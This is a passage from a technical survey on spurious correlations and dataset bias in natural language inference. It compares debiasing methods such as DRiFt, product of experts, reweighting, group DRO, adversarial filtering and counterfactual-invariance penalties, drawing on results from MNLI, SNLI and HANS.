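The experiment described above, which put label names at the start of SNLI hypotheses, also tested DRiFt. The biased model was a BERT classifier that saw only the hypothesis, to imitate a developer who suspects that the bias is in the hypothesis but doesn't know what it is. At a cheating rate of 0.9, DRiFt lost at most about 5 points of accuracy, compared with about 20 for ordinary training.

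He and colleagues compared this with a best case in which the biased model recognises every deliberately correct name and guesses on the other pairs. DRiFt would then be equivalent to training only on the pairs with random names. Training this way was more accurate than ordinary training at every cheating rate, and its accuracy fell at high rates only because few such pairs remain (about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs at a rate of 0.9). No real model that sees only the name could match the ideal biased model, because it could not tell random names from deliberate ones. DRiFt with the hypothesis-only model scored lower than the best case, which He and colleagues attribute to the biased model also using legitimate information from the hypothesis.

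At a cheating rate of 1, all the models guessed at random on the test set, with or without DRiFt. The name matches the label in every training pair, so an ordinary model can reach a perfect training score from the name alone. In DRiFt, the biased model is right with certainty every time, so the gap is always zero and the second model learns nothing. The formula also fails, because p(y | x) and p(y | b) are both zero for every label other than the one named, and dividing one by the other gives no information about p(g | y). Training has to include some pairs in which the cue and the meaning disagree. He and colleagues conclude that if there are none, developers have to collect or construct them.

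### Results on HANS

For the natural cues in MNLI, He and colleagues compared three biased models. The hypothesis-only classifier had 52.5% accuracy on MNLI. A model that saw the words of both sentences without their order scored 66.1%. The third model used features hand-picked from known errors, including word overlap, negation and the difference in length, and scored 65.4%. On HANS, this third model predicted "entailment" every time, so it had captured the overlap cue completely.

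The table shows BERT's F1 score on HANS's non-entailed pairs after training on MNLI. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "non-entailment" answers that are right) and recall (the share of non-entailed pairs that the model labels correctly). Random guessing would give an F1 of about 50.

| Training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
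| Ordinary | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 | 84.5% |
| DRiFt, hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 | 84.3% |
| DRiFt, bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 | 82.1% |
| DRiFt, hand-picked features | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 | 81.7% |

F1 on the entailed pairs also rose, on lexical overlap from 67.2 to between 77.4 and 84.7, so the gains did not come from answering "non-entailment" more often regardless of the pair. But five of the nine DRiFt scores on non-entailed pairs are still below chance.

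Averaged over the three patterns, the hand-picked features did best (57.7, against about 48 for the other two), and He and colleagues conclude that a biased model helps more if it captures the cue more precisely. The lexical-overlap results don't fit this conclusion, because the largest gain there came from the hypothesis-only model, which isn't given the premise and so can't measure how many words the two sentences share.

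Some of the gain in the table may be due to longer training. He and colleagues trained BERT for four epochs (passes through the data) in the ordinary way and for eight with DRiFt, because DRiFt converged slowly. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a talk by the DRiFt paper's lead author, reports later work in which accuracy on HANS kept rising after accuracy on MNLI had levelled off, and in which pre-trained models with longer fine-tuning outperformed debiasing.

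Discounting the cue lowers accuracy on MNLI by at most 2.8 points for BERT but by much more for weaker models. An older model that compares individual words and ignores their order fell from 72.2% to 56.3% when the biased model was the bag of words. Since the older model is close to a bag of words, it had little left to learn.

### Varying the weight on the cue

Clark and colleagues, working at the same time, trained models on the same product of outputs. Their derivation accounts for how common each label is by dividing p(y | b) by p(y), so that the second model estimates p(y | g) instead of p(g | y). This division makes no difference for MNLI, because its labels are equally common, and they left p(y) out.

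Their main addition addresses cases in which the cue is more reliable on some examples than on others. They raise the biased model's probability to a power w(x), which the second model learns to set for each input:

p_a(y | x) ∝ p_s(y | x)^w(x) × p_d(y | x)

Setting w = 1 gives the plain product, and w = 0 gives ordinary training. In the experiment where a marker revealed whether an artificial cue was reliable, the plain product had overcorrected. The learned weight was zero when the marker showed the cue was useless and about 1.9 otherwise. Accuracy on test data with a random cue was 63.2% after ordinary training, 71.9% with the plain product and 75.8% with the learned weight. A model trained with the cue already randomised scored 78.9%, which is the most these methods could be expected to reach.

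Because the weight w is learned, the second model can set it close to zero everywhere and learn the cue itself. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the biased model's contribution away from a uniform distribution. They tested the methods on questions about images, using a dataset in which the usual answer to each type of question differs between training and test. For questions beginning "What sport", for instance, the usual answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. Ordinary training scored 39.2%, the plain product 39.9%, the learned weight 48.7%, and the learned weight with the penalty 52.1%. The last figure is optimistic because they chose the strength of the penalty using test performance. They acknowledge that they had no other data in which the cue had changed.

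On HANS, the elaborate versions helped BERT less than the plain product did. The plain product raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 67.9%, while the learned weight raised it to 64.0%, or 66.2% with the penalty added. A simple baseline that gives less weight to examples the biased model gets right scored highest, at 69.2%.

### Reweighting and worst-group training

Instead of changing the loss through a second model, a developer can change how much each example counts. Puli and colleagues derive the weight that makes cue and label independent. Multiplying the training distribution by p(y) / p(y | b) gives

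[ p(y) / p(y | b) ] × p(b) p(y | b) p(x | y, b) = p(b) p(y) p(x | y, b)

In the worked example, a negated contradiction gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and a negated entailment gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. Their shares of the training data change from 16% and 4% to 10% each. Contradictions and entailments without negation each become 40%, so the weighted data match Q exactly.

With balanced labels and unlimited data, DRiFt arrives at the same predictor that is best on the reweighted data. The methods can differ a great deal when data is limited, because reweighting may give a few rare examples much of the total weight.

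Clark and colleagues' baseline used a different weight, one minus the probability that the biased model gives the correct label. With two labels, this also balances the labels within each value of the cue, but with three it may not. In one of their tests, an artificial cue indicated the correct label only 3% of the time, so it mostly ruled a label out. Their weights are 0.97 for the rare pairs in which the indicated label is correct and about 0.52 for the others. The indicated label then works out to be correct in still only about 6% of the weighted data. This baseline scored 70.4% on data with a random cue, against 77.3% for the product. Clark and colleagues take the result as a sign of a general weakness in reweighting, but weighting by p(y) / p(y | b) would have made the indicated label correct in one third of the weighted data, though each rare pair would have had about 16 times the weight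 of any other pair.

Puli and colleagues also show that reweighting may not be enough when a feature mixes cue and label. In their example, the input is two noisy measurements, one of the label minus the cue and the other of the label plus the cue. Even after reweighting, the best predictor weights the measurements to suit the cue's distribution in training, and it can do worse than a predictor that ignores the input when the cue's relation to the label changes. The sum of the measurements is safe to use because the cue cancels out. They therefore add a second step that searches for a representation of the input such that, once it is known, the cue adds no information about the label. For negation in NLI, the full input already meets this condition because the sentence itself shows whether it contains "not".

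Reweighting prepares a model for one target distribution, in which the cue is uninformative, whereas group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) prepares it for the worst of many. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided MNLI into six groups, one for each combination of a label with the presence or absence of negation. Their method minimises the highest group loss, which is also the highest average loss over any mixture of the groups. These mixtures include every change in p(y | b), as well as changes in how common negation is. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it more when that group's loss is high.

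The smallest group, entailments with a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The table shows BERT's average and worst-group accuracy.

| Training | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Sampling all six groups equally often | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

With equal sampling, each example in the smallest group appears about 23 times as often as it otherwise would. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasised the rare group. On two image datasets, equal sampling did nearly as well as group DRO.

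Group DRO worked on MNLI only with early stopping. A large network trained for long enough gets almost every training example right, so no group has a high loss for the method to reduce. When trained that long, BERT was at least 99% accurate on every group in the training set, but its worst-group test accuracy was 66.4% with group DRO and 65.7% without it. With early stopping, the figures were 77.7% and 66.0%. Choosing when to stop also requires a validation set divided into groups.

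The methods differ in how much a developer must know about the cue. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples. A short program can assign these labels if the cue is a negation word, but if the cue is the background of a photo, someone may have to label each image. Reweighting needs an estimate of p(y | b) for each example, which a model of the cue can supply. DRiFt and the methods of Clark and colleagues need only a biased model, which can take the whole hypothesis as input, so the developer doesn't have to identify the cue within it. But a biased model with such a broad input may also learn useful information, which the second model will then discount too.

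### Methods for unknown cues

Developers often don't know which cues their data contain. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) proposed a framework for using methods such as the product of models without specifying a cue in advance. They report that the methods kept their gains on challenge sets. Another method, JTT (Just Train Twice), trains an ordinary model, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round of training.

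Such methods replace knowledge of the cue with an assumption about the model. According to *Let Samples Speak* (2025), a common assumption is that an ordinarily trained model is itself biased, so its behaviour reveals the cue. A method that relies on this assumption also emphasises examples the model gets wrong because they are mislabelled or hard. The assumption also helps little when the model makes few mistakes in training.

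*UNMASK* compares the two approaches on the same task. BERT scored 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training on MNLI, 58.2% with JTT, and 63.8% with a product of models in which the biased model used identified cues. JTT, which is not told the cue, thus achieved about half the gain. It also lowered accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%, while the product left it unchanged. The HANS differences should be read with some caution because results vary between runs and between laboratories. The product's 63.8% is only 1.4 points above the 62.4% that Clark and colleagues got from BERT with no debiasing.

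*UNMASK* searches for cues automatically. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that checks an input for the pattern. Statistical tests discard patterns that don't predict a label. A language model then edits examples to remove each remaining pattern without changing the correct answer. If the classifier's prediction shifts, the method counts the pattern as one the classifier relies on. On MNLI, it recovered patterns including word overlap, negation and hypothesis length. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns that passed the statistical tests, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pre-trained model, relied on six. The method can only find patterns that a short program can check, which excludes cues such as topic or style.

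The best method for discounting a known cue can differ between datasets. On HANS, the product of models was among the best methods, and retraining only the classifier's last layer on balanced groups was no better than ordinary training. On a dataset of online comments, where mentions of demographic groups serve as cues for toxicity, retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% with ordinary training to 71.8%, while the product of models raised it to 66.0%.

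Most of the recent comparisons use images, and they too show an advantage for knowing the cue. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies for group DRO and JTT on four benchmarks. The two methods score about the same on photos of birds against land or water (86.5% and 86.7%), but group DRO scores 7 to 19 points higher on the other three. The bird result may understate group DRO, since Sagawa and colleagues reached 91.4% with it on those photos after more tuning.

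The comparison also understates what JTT needs. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing* lists JTT as a method without group labels, but *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) notes that JTT uses them in the validation set. The second paper's own method uses no group labels and no retraining. It raised worst-group accuracy on the bird photos from 45.9% to 63.8%, far below JTT's 86.7%, although its smaller network may explain part of the gap. *NeuronTune* (2025), which also trains without group labels, describes improving worst-group accuracy under these conditions as challenging.

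*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) also finds that many methods are described as "annotation-free" because nobody has to label the cue in each example, but most still need a person or a language model to name the cue. The paper proposes a method that needs neither and reports better results than earlier methods that adjust a finished model. Lin and colleagues showed that training data alone cannot identify the stable features, so any such method must get its preference for some features over others from elsewhere, whether from pre-training or from an assumption about what cues look like.

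## The view that every single-word correlation is spurious

Such a preference can come from a general claim about language. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that understanding a sentence means combining its words, so in a fair test of understanding no single word should predict the label. On this view, every word that predicts the label is a spurious cue, whether the association comes from a crowd worker's habit or from the word's meaning.

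### Competency problems

A competent speaker doesn't judge a film review by the word "amazing" alone, knowing that it can occur in negated or sarcastic sentences as well as in praise. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" correlates with a positive verdict in a random sample of real reviews, and that a system built only to sort reviews would benefit from using it. But they think the correlation reflects which words reviewers choose more than how sentences get their meaning, so a test of language understanding should not contain it.

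They define a competency problem as a task in which each feature, taken alone, leaves all labels equally likely. With two labels and features x_i that are each present or absent, this means

p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every i

Only combinations of features then give information about the label, as in Eisenstein's toy grammar of food reviews when half the sentences with each label contain a negation.

In He and colleagues' terms, the assumption fixes the target distribution Q in advance as an ideal one in which no single word predicts the label. A researcher can then look for bias in the training data alone, because any word with uneven labels under the training distribution P must relate to the label differently under Q. This is consistent with Lin and colleagues' proof, since the assumption about Q is extra information.

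Much depends on what counts as a single feature. A whole sentence pair could be one, and it would predict the label almost perfectly. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary but consider words an uncontroversial case. Their second application, deciding which word a prepositional phrase attaches to, is less clear-cut. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" attaches to the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" attaches to the noun. Gardner and colleagues treat each combination of a verb and a preposition as a feature and check whether it predicts the answer. "Have" with "of" predicts it almost perfectly, but they don't count this as an artifact, because "of" attaches to "have" only in archaic or idiosyncratic phrases. That exception is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of English rather than on their definition.

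### A model of biased collection

Gardner and colleagues explain how real datasets depart from the ideal by imagining a person who draws examples from the unbiased distribution and rejects some of them. If an example contains a certain word and has label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again.

Suppose the word is "amazing" and label 0 means a negative review. Half the examples drawn with "amazing" are positive, and the person keeps them all. The other half are negative, and the person keeps a share 1 − r of these. Among the examples that remain, the share of positive ones is therefore

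p(y = 1 | x_i) = (1/2) / [ 1/2 + (1 − r)/2 ] = 1 / (2 − r)

This is one half if r = 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. Gardner and colleagues offer the model as a rough approximation of how many kinds of human bias affect the data. They don't claim that anyone builds a dataset this way.

They also call the difference between the biased and unbiased distributions a covariate shift, which can be consistent with He and colleagues' account. If the full text determines the label, rejecting examples changes which texts occur but not the correct label of any text, so p(y | x) stays fixed. The relation between one word and the label, p(y | x_i), still changes. The model departs in one respect from He and colleagues' definition, which holds p(b) fixed, because rejection makes the word rarer. With r = 0.5, a word that occurs in 20% of unbiased examples occurs in about 16% of the collected ones.

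### Why more data does not help

In a dataset with n occurrences of the word, the observed share of label 1 varies by chance around p = 1/(2 − r). The variance of such a share is p(1 − p)/n, which here equals

(1 − r) / ( (2 − r)² n )

Gardner and colleagues print [ (1 − r) / (2 − r)² ]² / n, which squares a term that should not be squared. For r = 0.5 and 49 occurrences, the printed formula gives a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, when the correct figure is 6.7. The slip does no damage to their results, because their test for bias uses the standard formula:

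z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

Here p̂ is the observed share and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one half when there are two labels. The z-statistic is the number of standard errors between them. Replacing p̂ with its expected value, 1/(2 − r), gives z = r√n / (2 − r), and a one-sided test at the 1% level requires z to be at least 2.33.

If the person rejects half the negative examples (r = 0.5), two thirds of the remaining examples with the word are positive, and 49 occurrences are enough to reach the threshold. If the person rejects one in twenty (r = 0.05), 51.3% are positive, and reaching the threshold takes about 8,200 occurrences. At these counts, the test would still detect the bias only about half the time, since the observed share is as likely to fall below its expected value as above it.

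Collecting more examples by the same process doesn't change the bias, so the expected share stays at 51.3%. With 100 occurrences, the standard error is 5 points, so an excess of 1.3 points looks like chance. With 10,000, the standard error is half a point and the same excess is significant. Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets deviate more from competency problems as they grow, but this is true only because they define an artifact as a deviation that the test can detect.

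Hiring more annotators is more promising, because one person's habits may cancel out another's. But it can't remove habits the annotators share, such as those they pick up from the same instructions.

By the rule in the worked example above, a cue with a share of 51.3% would almost never override other evidence by itself, but the effects of many such words in a text can add up. Each word with r = 0.05 multiplies the odds of label 1 by 1/(1 − r), or 1.053. Twenty such words that favour the same label, if independent given the label, would multiply the odds by 2.8 and raise the probability from 50% to 74%.

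### Testing the words of SNLI

Gardner and colleagues calculated z for each of the 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ equal to one third because there are three labels. At the 1% level, about 280 unbiased words would fail the test by chance. They therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests and here raises the threshold to a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times exceeds this threshold if more than about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, the cutoff is only 35.7%.

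Very many words exceeded the threshold, many more than a ranking by pointwise mutual information would pick out. The words with the highest z are "for" and "to" for the neutral label, and "there" for entailment. None of these looks like a cue to a human reader. Common words like these often appear only slightly more with one label than with the others, but they occur so frequently that chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

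A high z is evidence that a bias exists, but it is a poor measure of the bias's size. "Nobody" occurs in 2,368 contradictions in the SNLI training set and in only 13 other pairs, which gives a z of 68. A word with 100,000 occurrences would have a higher z of 78 if just 45% of those occurrences had the same label. The test also treats repeated uses of a word in one example as independent, although they share a label, so it somewhat overstates the evidence for words that people tend to repeat.

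To test whether models learn these associations, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to ALBERT, a pre-trained language model fine-tuned on SNLI. They entered each word once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, then averaged the two probabilities the model gave each label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability of entailment was 14.7 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 12.5 points for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for a similar model was only 2.2 points.

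Gardner and colleagues caution that a one-word input is very unnatural and that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. The comparison also doesn't separate skew from frequency, because words with a high z tend to be both more skewed and more frequent. It shows that the model is somewhat biased toward a label even when it has no other words to combine, but not that words as mildly skewed as "for" change its predictions on real pairs.

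### Balancing too little and balancing too much

If every single-word correlation is spurious, one remedy is to build datasets without any. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) argues that this would leave other spurious correlations in place, and that balancing the data further would also remove information models need.

Their first argument uses a training set of four two-word reviews:

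| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set meets the competency condition. A model could get all four reviews right by learning what the words mean, or by memorising the pairs, for example that "very good" is positive. A model that memorised the pairs would misjudge "not very good" and could only guess at "good" on its own. Gardner and colleagues distrust single words because context can reverse them, but context can reverse pairs just as well. It can also reverse longer phrases such as "worst day ever", and sarcasm can reverse a whole sentence.

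One could also balance pairs of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate the result with the XOR function, whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neither input alone predicts the output, so the function is a competency problem. Balancing the pairs would mean adding, for every example, another with the same two inputs and the opposite output, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in general when all combinations of words up to the length of the longest text are balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing combinations up to some intermediate length would remove all the spurious correlations and keep enough of the useful ones.

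No correctly labeled dataset could reach that extreme, because it would need identical texts with opposite labels. This is also a problem for the competency view. In any task with clear answers, some combination of words has to predict the label, so being predictive can't by itself make a combination spurious. Gardner and colleagues limit their claim to single words, which is convenient for a statistical test, but Schwartz and Stanovsky's toy reviews suggest that combinations of words can be spurious too.

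They also argue that some correlations are worth learning. Speakers leave much of the context unsaid, and listeners fill it in with defaults. A person asked in 2022 who the president of the United States was would have answered "Joe Biden", although the right answer would be different if the conversation were about 2019 or a television series. People are usually happy to receive a gift, but a particular person may not be. A model trained on data balanced to remove such regularities would have no defaults to use when the context is missing.

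As with negation in the worked example above, whether to keep a default depends on the target distribution, which the competency assumption fixes by stipulation. That is easier to defend for testing than for training. Making the defaults useless does no harm to a test of whether a model can combine words, but a model trained on such data might lose something its users need. Gardner and colleagues say only that one would "presumably" want competency data for training as well.

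Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social stereotypes, such as an association between a profession and a gender, which they think developers have good reason to remove. For other correlations, they would add more examples of negation, sarcasm and metaphor to the training data and let models decline to answer. They tested a sentiment classifier on the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which doesn't indicate whether the writer liked the film. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence, and three methods of tracing its decision all ranked "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. They note that one sentence doesn't show how common the problem is.

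### Editing and filtering examples

Developers have tried to balance data by editing or removing examples. An editor might change a few words of a review and label the new version. Suppose two thirds of the original reviews containing a certain word are positive. If the editors keep that word and always reverse the verdict, only one third of the edited reviews containing it will be positive, so the word will predict a negative review instead. If they reverse the verdict half the time, half of the edited reviews will be positive.

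Gardner and colleagues proved that, under strong independence assumptions, the only practical way for such edits to remove a bias is to reverse the label half the time. They then examined two existing sets of edited examples. In a set of yes/no questions about a paragraph, the edits changed the label in 43% of cases for the median word, and almost no word in the edited questions had significantly uneven labels. In a set of film reviews, every edit reversed the label, and the words' labels were about as uneven after editing as before.

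Adversarial filtering removes examples that a model predicts easily, without anyone naming a cue. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the best-known version, AFLite, which needs less computation than an earlier method by Zellers and colleagues and applies more widely. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tenth of the data and used it to turn every other example into a list of numbers. They then trained many linear classifiers on random subsets of these examples and recorded how often the classifiers got each held-out example right. They deleted the most predictable examples and repeated the process on the rest.

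The strictest filter reduced the training set from 550,000 pairs to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% on the original data to 62.6% on the filtered data. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of RoBERTa's drop must come from removing examples that are easy for good reasons. The filter also left some cues in the data, since a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypothesis still scored 48.5%, well above the one third expected from guessing.

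Training on a less strictly filtered set of 182,000 pairs did help RoBERTa on HANS, compared with training on all of SNLI. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 88.4% to 94.1% for lexical overlap, from 28.2% to 46.3% for subsequences and from 21.7% to 38.5% for constituents. The last two are still below chance, and accuracy on the distraction part of the stress tests did not improve.

Schwartz and Stanovsky regard filtering as another form of balancing, with the same limit. A stronger model finds subtler patterns, so a filter based on it deletes more, and a filter based on a perfect model would leave only examples with no pattern to learn. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, came close to this on MNLI when they filtered test examples with 18 different models. With the strongest as the filter,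 no model scored above 45%, although most score between 80% and 90% on the full set. The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter, and human annotators had disagreed on a disproportionate number of the remaining examples. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on cues.

### Whether balanced data removes the learned bias

Reweighting allows a more direct test because it balances the words without deleting or rewriting anything. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) weighted the training examples to make the labels as even as possible for thousands of words at once. They did this for SNLI, MNLI, QNLI (whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and QQP (whether two questions are duplicates).

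The method failed on MNLI and left the words less balanced than before. MNLI's words were already the most balanced of the four datasets. On average, a label's share among examples with a given word differed from its overall share by 2.2 percentage points. Yet BERT learned the word-overlap shortcut from MNLI. Overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a dataset can come close to the competency condition for words and still contain a strong cue.

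On the other three datasets, the gap shrank for single words but grew for pairs of adjacent words. The table gives both gaps in percentage points. The figures for pairs are based on 200 pairs chosen at random.

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 12.2 |
| QNLI | 4.2 | 1.2 | 13.4 | 17.3 |
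| QQP | 15.4 | 4.7 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

The word "nobody" in SNLI suggests how this can happen. It appears in 2,368 pairs labeled contradiction and 13 pairs with other labels. To balance it, those 13 pairs would need twice the total weight of the 2,368, or about 364 times the weight per example. Any other phrases in the 13 pairs would then become strongly associated with those pairs' labels.

Serrano and colleagues next checked whether models trained on the reweighted data were still biased. They took the words most strongly associated with each label and divided the test examples containing them into those with the word's usual label and those with a different one. A model that doesn't rely on the words should be about equally accurate on both groups. For RoBERTa trained on the original SNLI, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was at most about 10⁻²³. After reweighting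 it was about 10⁻¹⁴, which is weaker evidence of bias but still overwhelming. The results on QQP were similar. On QNLI the evidence was marginal before reweighting and absent afterward.

Serrano and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch, because the remaining bias might have come from pre-training. These networks were biased on all three datasets, with or without reweighting. They say that reweighting weakened the evidence of bias here too, but in their results for QQP the evidence got stronger, going from about 10⁻⁶³⁸ to 10⁻⁷⁶².

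Serrano and colleagues suggest that the models may learn the word associations indirectly, through the word pairs. The small number of different examples of a word with an unusual label may also matter, because giving an example more weight doesn't add new ones. The poor quality of some of these examples may matter too. If they are harder or mislabelled, a model could do worse on them without relying on the word. In SNLI, the reweighting closed less than a third of the average gap for single words, so that experiment tested only partly balanced data. Serrano and colleagues conclude that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to remove bias from models. Their results support this for reweighting by single words, but provide less evidence about other ways of changing the data.

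Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, had more success with a broader approach. They used the language model GPT-2 to write new NLI examples, and discarded examples that contained features with a high z-statistic. Their features included word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 54.4% after training on MNLI to 67.7% after training on the filtered mixture of old and new examples, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by a little over one point.

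Part of BERT's gain may come from the size of the new training set and from filtering by a stronger model, rather than from the balancing. The set was almost twice as large as MNLI, and RoBERTa-large had first removed generated examples to whose labels it assigned low confidence. When Wu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large itself on a balanced version of the data, its accuracy on HANS rose only from 75.7% to 78.7%.

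When GPT-2 was not specially trained to avoid SNLI's cues, it reproduced them so closely that the filter rejected about 85% of its output. Generated text also introduces new cues. *FinNLI* (2025), a benchmark of NLI examples about finance, reports that the language model Llama used "may", "might" and "influence" mainly in hypotheses for neutral pairs. The same filter lowered the z-statistics, but "no" still had a z of 30.6 for contradiction after filtering.

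## The view that a spurious cue is one without causal bearing on the label

Balancing does not distinguish words that affect the right answer from words that only predict it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant. Changing the director's name leaves the review positive, but changing "brilliant" to "dull" makes it negative. On the causal view, only the name is a spurious cue, even if both words predict positive reviews equally well.

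### Counterfactual invariance

Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside while leaving everything else alone, as a tester does by replacing the director's name. A counterfactual describes what one example would have been like if the variable had taken another value. On a common view, a correlation is causal if intervening on one variable changes the other; otherwise, statisticians call it spurious. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) illustrates the difference with tides and moonlight. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so the tides predict how bright the night is, but altering the tide would not change the light. This correlation is spurious in the statisticians' sense but stable enough to be useful, so it would not count as dataset bias under He and colleagues' definition.

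Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn the causal idea into a requirement on models. Let Z be a variable that should not influence the prediction, such as the genre of a film in a task about ratings. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had had the value z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

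apart from cases with zero probability. Nobody can check this directly on ordinary data, because a reviewer writes about the film as it is and never produces the version for another genre. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that do show up in ordinary data. The consequences depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

### Two causal structures

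In predicting whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, the text causes the label, because shoppers read the review before they vote. The label causes the text when the task is to predict a film critic's star rating, because the critic forms an opinion first and writes the review to express it. On this account, the label also causes the text in NLI datasets such as SNLI and MNLI, because crowd workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it.

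In either structure, Z and the label can be correlated even though neither causes the other. One reason is confounding, where both have a common cause. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothes, and book buyers may be readier to vote a review helpful. Positive reviews will then look more helpful than negative ones across the whole shop. The other reason is selection, where an example's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Z and the label. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror then predicts a high rating in the dataset, whether or not it does among films in general.

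An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z does not affect. Veitch and colleagues don't need to know which words make up this part. From the causal structure alone they derive how the predictions of any invariant predictor must relate to Z:

| Structure | Source of the correlation between Z and the label | Condition on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding, selection or both | Independent of Z among examples with the same label |
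| Text causes label | Confounding only | Independent of Z overall |
| Text causes label | Selection only, if the correlation is purely spurious | Independent of Z among examples with the same label |

"Purely spurious" here means that, given Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

The worked example with negation shows why the two conditions conflict. The predictor that follows g is right 75% of the time for each label, with or without a negation, so among pairs with the same label its predictions are independent of negation. But under P it predicts "contradiction" for 65% of negated pairs and only 46% of the others, because more of the negated pairs are contradictions. Forcing these two shares to be equal would penalise the predictor that works best under Q.

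Veitch and colleagues enforce a condition by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty measures the distance between the distributions of the model's predictions for different values of Z, either overall or separately for each label. They tested both versions with BERT. In the first test, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to very common words in clothing reviews, so that the suffix predicted the star rating in training, then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews. The penalty within each label is the right one here because the star rating causes the text. At best, 1.4% of predictions still changed with the suffix under this penalty, compared with 2.8% under the overall penalty. The overall penalty also made predictions much less accurate when it was strong enough to make them stable.

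The choice of penalty also mattered with real cues. In one task, the model predicted from a review whether the product was tagged as clothing, with sentiment as the cue. The overall penalty made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than ordinary training did. On MNLI, with negation as Z, the penalty within each label greatly improved accuracy on the worst of Sagawa and colleagues' six groups and lowered average accuracy only slightly, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. When Veitch and colleagues made the penalty too strong, the model gave the same answer to every pair, which made it perfectly invariant but reduced its accuracy on the worst group to zero.

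The penalties enforce independence, which is weaker than invariance. In *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often a change in Z would change a prediction. For example, suppose Z is the result of a fair coin toss, a second fair coin is hidden, and the output is 1 when the two coins differ. The output is 1 half the time whatever Z is, so it is independent of Z, yet turning over the first coin would always change it. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge the gap between independence and invariance, and their case that the penalties work in practice rests on the experiments.

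Fawkes and Evans also prove that, for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses nothing that Z affects. If Z affects every variable, only a constant predictor qualifies. This result may not apply to text, even though a writer's mood or style could affect every word. "Almost all" refers to models with arbitrary probabilities, and language is hardly arbitrary. Two quite different wordings can mean exactly the same thing, and "almost all" leaves out models with coincidences of this kind.

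### What invariance guarantees under a shift

Veitch and colleagues call P and Q causally compatible if they have the same causal structure and the same label proportions, and differ only in the distribution of the confounder or in the rule of selection. Their main theorem concerns the invariant predictor with the lowest loss under P, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy. This predictor also has the lowest loss of all invariant predictors under every compatible Q, provided that one of the following holds:

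- The label causes the text.
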